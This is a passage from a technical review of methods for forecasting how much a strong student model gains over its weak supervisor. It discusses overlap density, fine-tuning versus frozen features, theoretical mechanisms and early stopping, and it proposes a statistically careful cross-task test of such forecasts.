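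With a few hundred trusted labels, one could calculate the supervisor's errors and measure how well the strong features predict them. A simple fit would overestimate the gap, as with H-score on small samples. If the errors were pure noise with a mean square of 0.2, a fit with 50 directions and 200 examples would still give an apparent gap of about $0.2\times50/200=0.05$. Cross-validation removes this bias but leaves a noisy estimate.

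A simpler option with frozen features is to train a linear student on the weak labels and compare it with its supervisor on the trusted examples. If the two disagree on 10% of inputs and the true gain is near zero, the gain estimated from 200 trusted examples has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large gain but not to rank tasks whose gains differ by a point or two. Training the student takes much more compute with full fine-tuning, so a forecast from features would be more valuable there.

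### Overlap between easy and hard patterns

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) proposes overlap density as a forecast of the gain. This is the share of examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the weak supervisor and the strong student can both use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. The supervisor labels these examples correctly by using the easy pattern, and the student can then learn the hard pattern from them. This helps the student with examples that contain only the hard pattern, on which the supervisor does badly. The forecast depends on the task but needs no true labels beyond those used to train the supervisor.

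These patterns are not directly observable, so the method estimates the overlap in two steps. It first classifies examples as hard-only if the supervisor's confidence in its predictions for them is low. To find overlap among the remaining examples, it then measures how similar each one's features are to those of the hard-only examples. A standard method for detecting breaks in a series sets the confidence and similarity thresholds.

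Shin and colleagues tested the idea on 19 language datasets, with Qwen1.5-0.5B as the supervisor and a linear probe on Llama 3 8B as the student. For each dataset, they varied the training set's overlap share from 0% to 100%. The student's accuracy generally rose with the share. It could fall below the supervisor's accuracy when there was little overlap, and it sometimes approached the ceiling when there was a lot.

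Label accuracy could also explain this result. The examples without overlap include those on which the supervisor had low confidence, and many of those labels are probably wrong. Raising the overlap share therefore also makes the labels more accurate, which would help any student. Comparing training sets with equally accurate labels would separate the effect of overlap from that of label accuracy.

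The experiment also varies the overlap within each dataset, so it doesn't show that datasets with more natural overlap have larger gains. This would be easy to check, because the method gives a value for every dataset.

### When training changes the features

All the formulas above describe a student with frozen features. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, used the same pair of models as Shin and colleagues but fine-tuned the student with LoRA. Four of its 25 datasets were uninformative because the supervisor, student and ceiling all had almost perfect scores. The student beat its supervisor on the other 21.

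EleutherAI also fitted a logistic regression probe and a nearest-neighbour probe to the weak labels, using activations from the middle layer of the pretrained Llama model. Both did poorly on many datasets, with extremely low PGRs on some, though they occasionally beat the fine-tuned student. Changing the layer or the regularisation strength did not clearly improve the results.

The logistic probe is close to the student that the two-projection theorem describes. Even a perfect forecast of the probe's accuracy would therefore have been a poor forecast for the fine-tuned student on many of these datasets. The comparison is somewhat unfair to frozen features, because each probe used one layer, while Xue and colleagues got their best results for full fine-tuning by combining all layers.

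Both studies can be right. Suppose fine-tuning improves on a linear head by ten points on one task and not at all on another. The norm can still rank the supervisors within each task, but the ranking of tasks may change completely.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that weak supervision can make a model learn a feature it did not have. In their setup, each task depends on a single direction in input space. The strong model has learned a subspace containing this direction in pretraining, but not the direction itself. For example, it may have learned which 128 of 1,024 dimensions matter for a task but not which combination of them to use. A small supervisor, specialised in the task, labels inputs drawn mostly from that subspace, and the strong model trains one step at a time on a transformed version of these labels.

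A constant fraction of the student's neurons for the task then provably align closely with the correct direction. If the subspace has $s$ dimensions, this takes about $s^{3/2}$ steps (ignoring logarithmic factors), regardless of the input dimension. In a simulation with $s=128$, neurons started with an alignment of around 0.09, where 1 is perfect. Those that met the theorem's conditions reached about 0.95 within 10,000 steps. Before training, a linear head on these neurons could have used almost none of the relevant signal, so a score based on frozen features would have greatly underestimated the student's performance after training.

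The theorem applies only when the target is an even polynomial of the hidden direction, and the proof covers the learned directions but not the accuracy of the final predictions. The student's alignment error also cannot fall below a limit set partly by the supervisor's error. Awano and Suzuki say the student surpasses its supervisor because it learns the task while keeping abilities that the supervisor never had. This is a weaker claim than saying the student is more accurate on the task itself, which is what PGR measures.

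The outcome also depends on how long the student trains and on how much data. In Oliveira and Paquette's model, a student trained for a time $t$ has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\psi t}$ of the supervisor's signal along a direction with eigenvalue $\psi$. This fraction plays the role of the smoothed projection $P_s$. Early in training, the student has learned only the strong directions, and most of the supervisor's errors may lie outside them. If it trains indefinitely, it reproduces the supervisor exactly and the gain disappears. If the target has components along both strong and weak directions, no single stopping time suits them all.

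Yao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulations of 2,000 training steps. Students with a good starting point quickly overtook the supervisor, then slowly drifted back towards its error. Those with a poor starting point never overtook it.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small convolutional network that learns its own features from a linear supervisor's labels. The images contain easy patterns, hard patterns or both. When data are scarce, the network either becomes nearly perfect or overfits harmfully, depending on the number of examples. When data are abundant, it improves early in training, but in the paper's simulations continued training removed most of the gain. The initial features and the task are the same in all these cases, so a forecast based only on them could not distinguish between the outcomes.

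*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion for linear regression. It splits the error in transfer between models into feature mismatch, noise passed on by the teacher, and error from the student's own training. The two-projection formula mainly describes the mismatch. It can represent the student's training only through the effective penalty, which a user has to guess.

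### A test across tasks

The experiments above vary the supervisor, the training data or the stopping time. Yao and colleagues vary the strong model's pretraining checkpoint. Testing whether any of these quantities can forecast which tasks will show large gains would require varying only the task, with the pair of models and the training method fixed.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) predicts how a language model's accuracy on a task will change during pretraining, using the accuracy curves of other tasks and the similarity between the model's internal representations of the tasks. For 26 held-out tasks that combine simpler skills, such as translating a word from French and capitalizing it, the predictions explained between 67% and 84% of the variance, depending on the model. A similar method could estimate the weak-to-strong gain on a new task from the gains on tasks that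 the strong model represents similarly, but it would first need measured gains for many tasks.

A convincing test would compare at least these forecasts:

| Forecast | True labels needed | Can differ between tasks on the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of $P_s(I-P_w)$ | None | No |
| Misfit of a linear student | Only to train the supervisor | Yes |
| Overlap density | Only to train the supervisor | Yes |
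| Two-projection formula with labels | A trusted sample | Yes |
| Supervisor's accuracy | A trusted sample | Yes |
| Strong model's accuracy before fine-tuning | A trusted sample | Yes |
| Linear probe on the strong model | A trusted sample | Yes |

The last three are the baselines. The supervisor's accuracy shows how much room for improvement there is, and the other two show how much information about the task the strong model already has. A forecast that combines both models' features is worth its complexity only if it predicts something these three don't.

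The researchers would need to publish their forecasts, and the settings behind them, before training any students. Otherwise they could choose the settings that happen to fit the results. Among 98 independent forecasts with no predictive value, the best would typically have a correlation of about 0.5 with the gains on 21 tasks. Different settings of the same norm give similar forecasts, so selection would inflate the correlation less than this, but choosing the settings on a separate group of tasks avoids the problem. Before training, they should also set the rule for excluding saturated tasks, such as EleutherAI's four.

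Each task needs several training runs. Suppose the true gains have a standard deviation of 4 points across tasks and a single run adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. A perfect forecast would then correlate at only about 0.8 with the measured gains. Averaging five runs would raise this to 0.95, if the noise comes only from training. Each repetition should retrain the supervisor, the student and the ceiling, because noise in any of the three affects PGR.

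The supervisor's accuracy is the baseline, so if chance raises it by two points on the test set, the measured gain is two points too low. The baseline and the gain would then be negatively correlated even if their true values were unrelated. Measuring the baseline on examples that aren't used to calculate the gain prevents this.

The hardest requirement to meet is having enough tasks. With 21 tasks, as in EleutherAI's study, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.77, so the forecast could be anywhere from nearly useless to very good. With 80 tasks, the interval would be 0.31 to 0.65. Both calculations assume that the tasks are independent. But common collections contain several datasets of the same kind, such as the ETHICS tests of moral judgement, which provide less information than the same number of independent tasks.

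A direct way to compare the forecasts is to leave out one family of related tasks at a time, fit a simple model of the gain to the remaining tasks, and predict the gains for the family left out. The researchers would do this once with the three baselines alone and once with the new forecast added. The difference in prediction error would measure how much the new forecast contributes. The researchers should report it for both the gain in points and PGR, with errors on a common scale across tasks.
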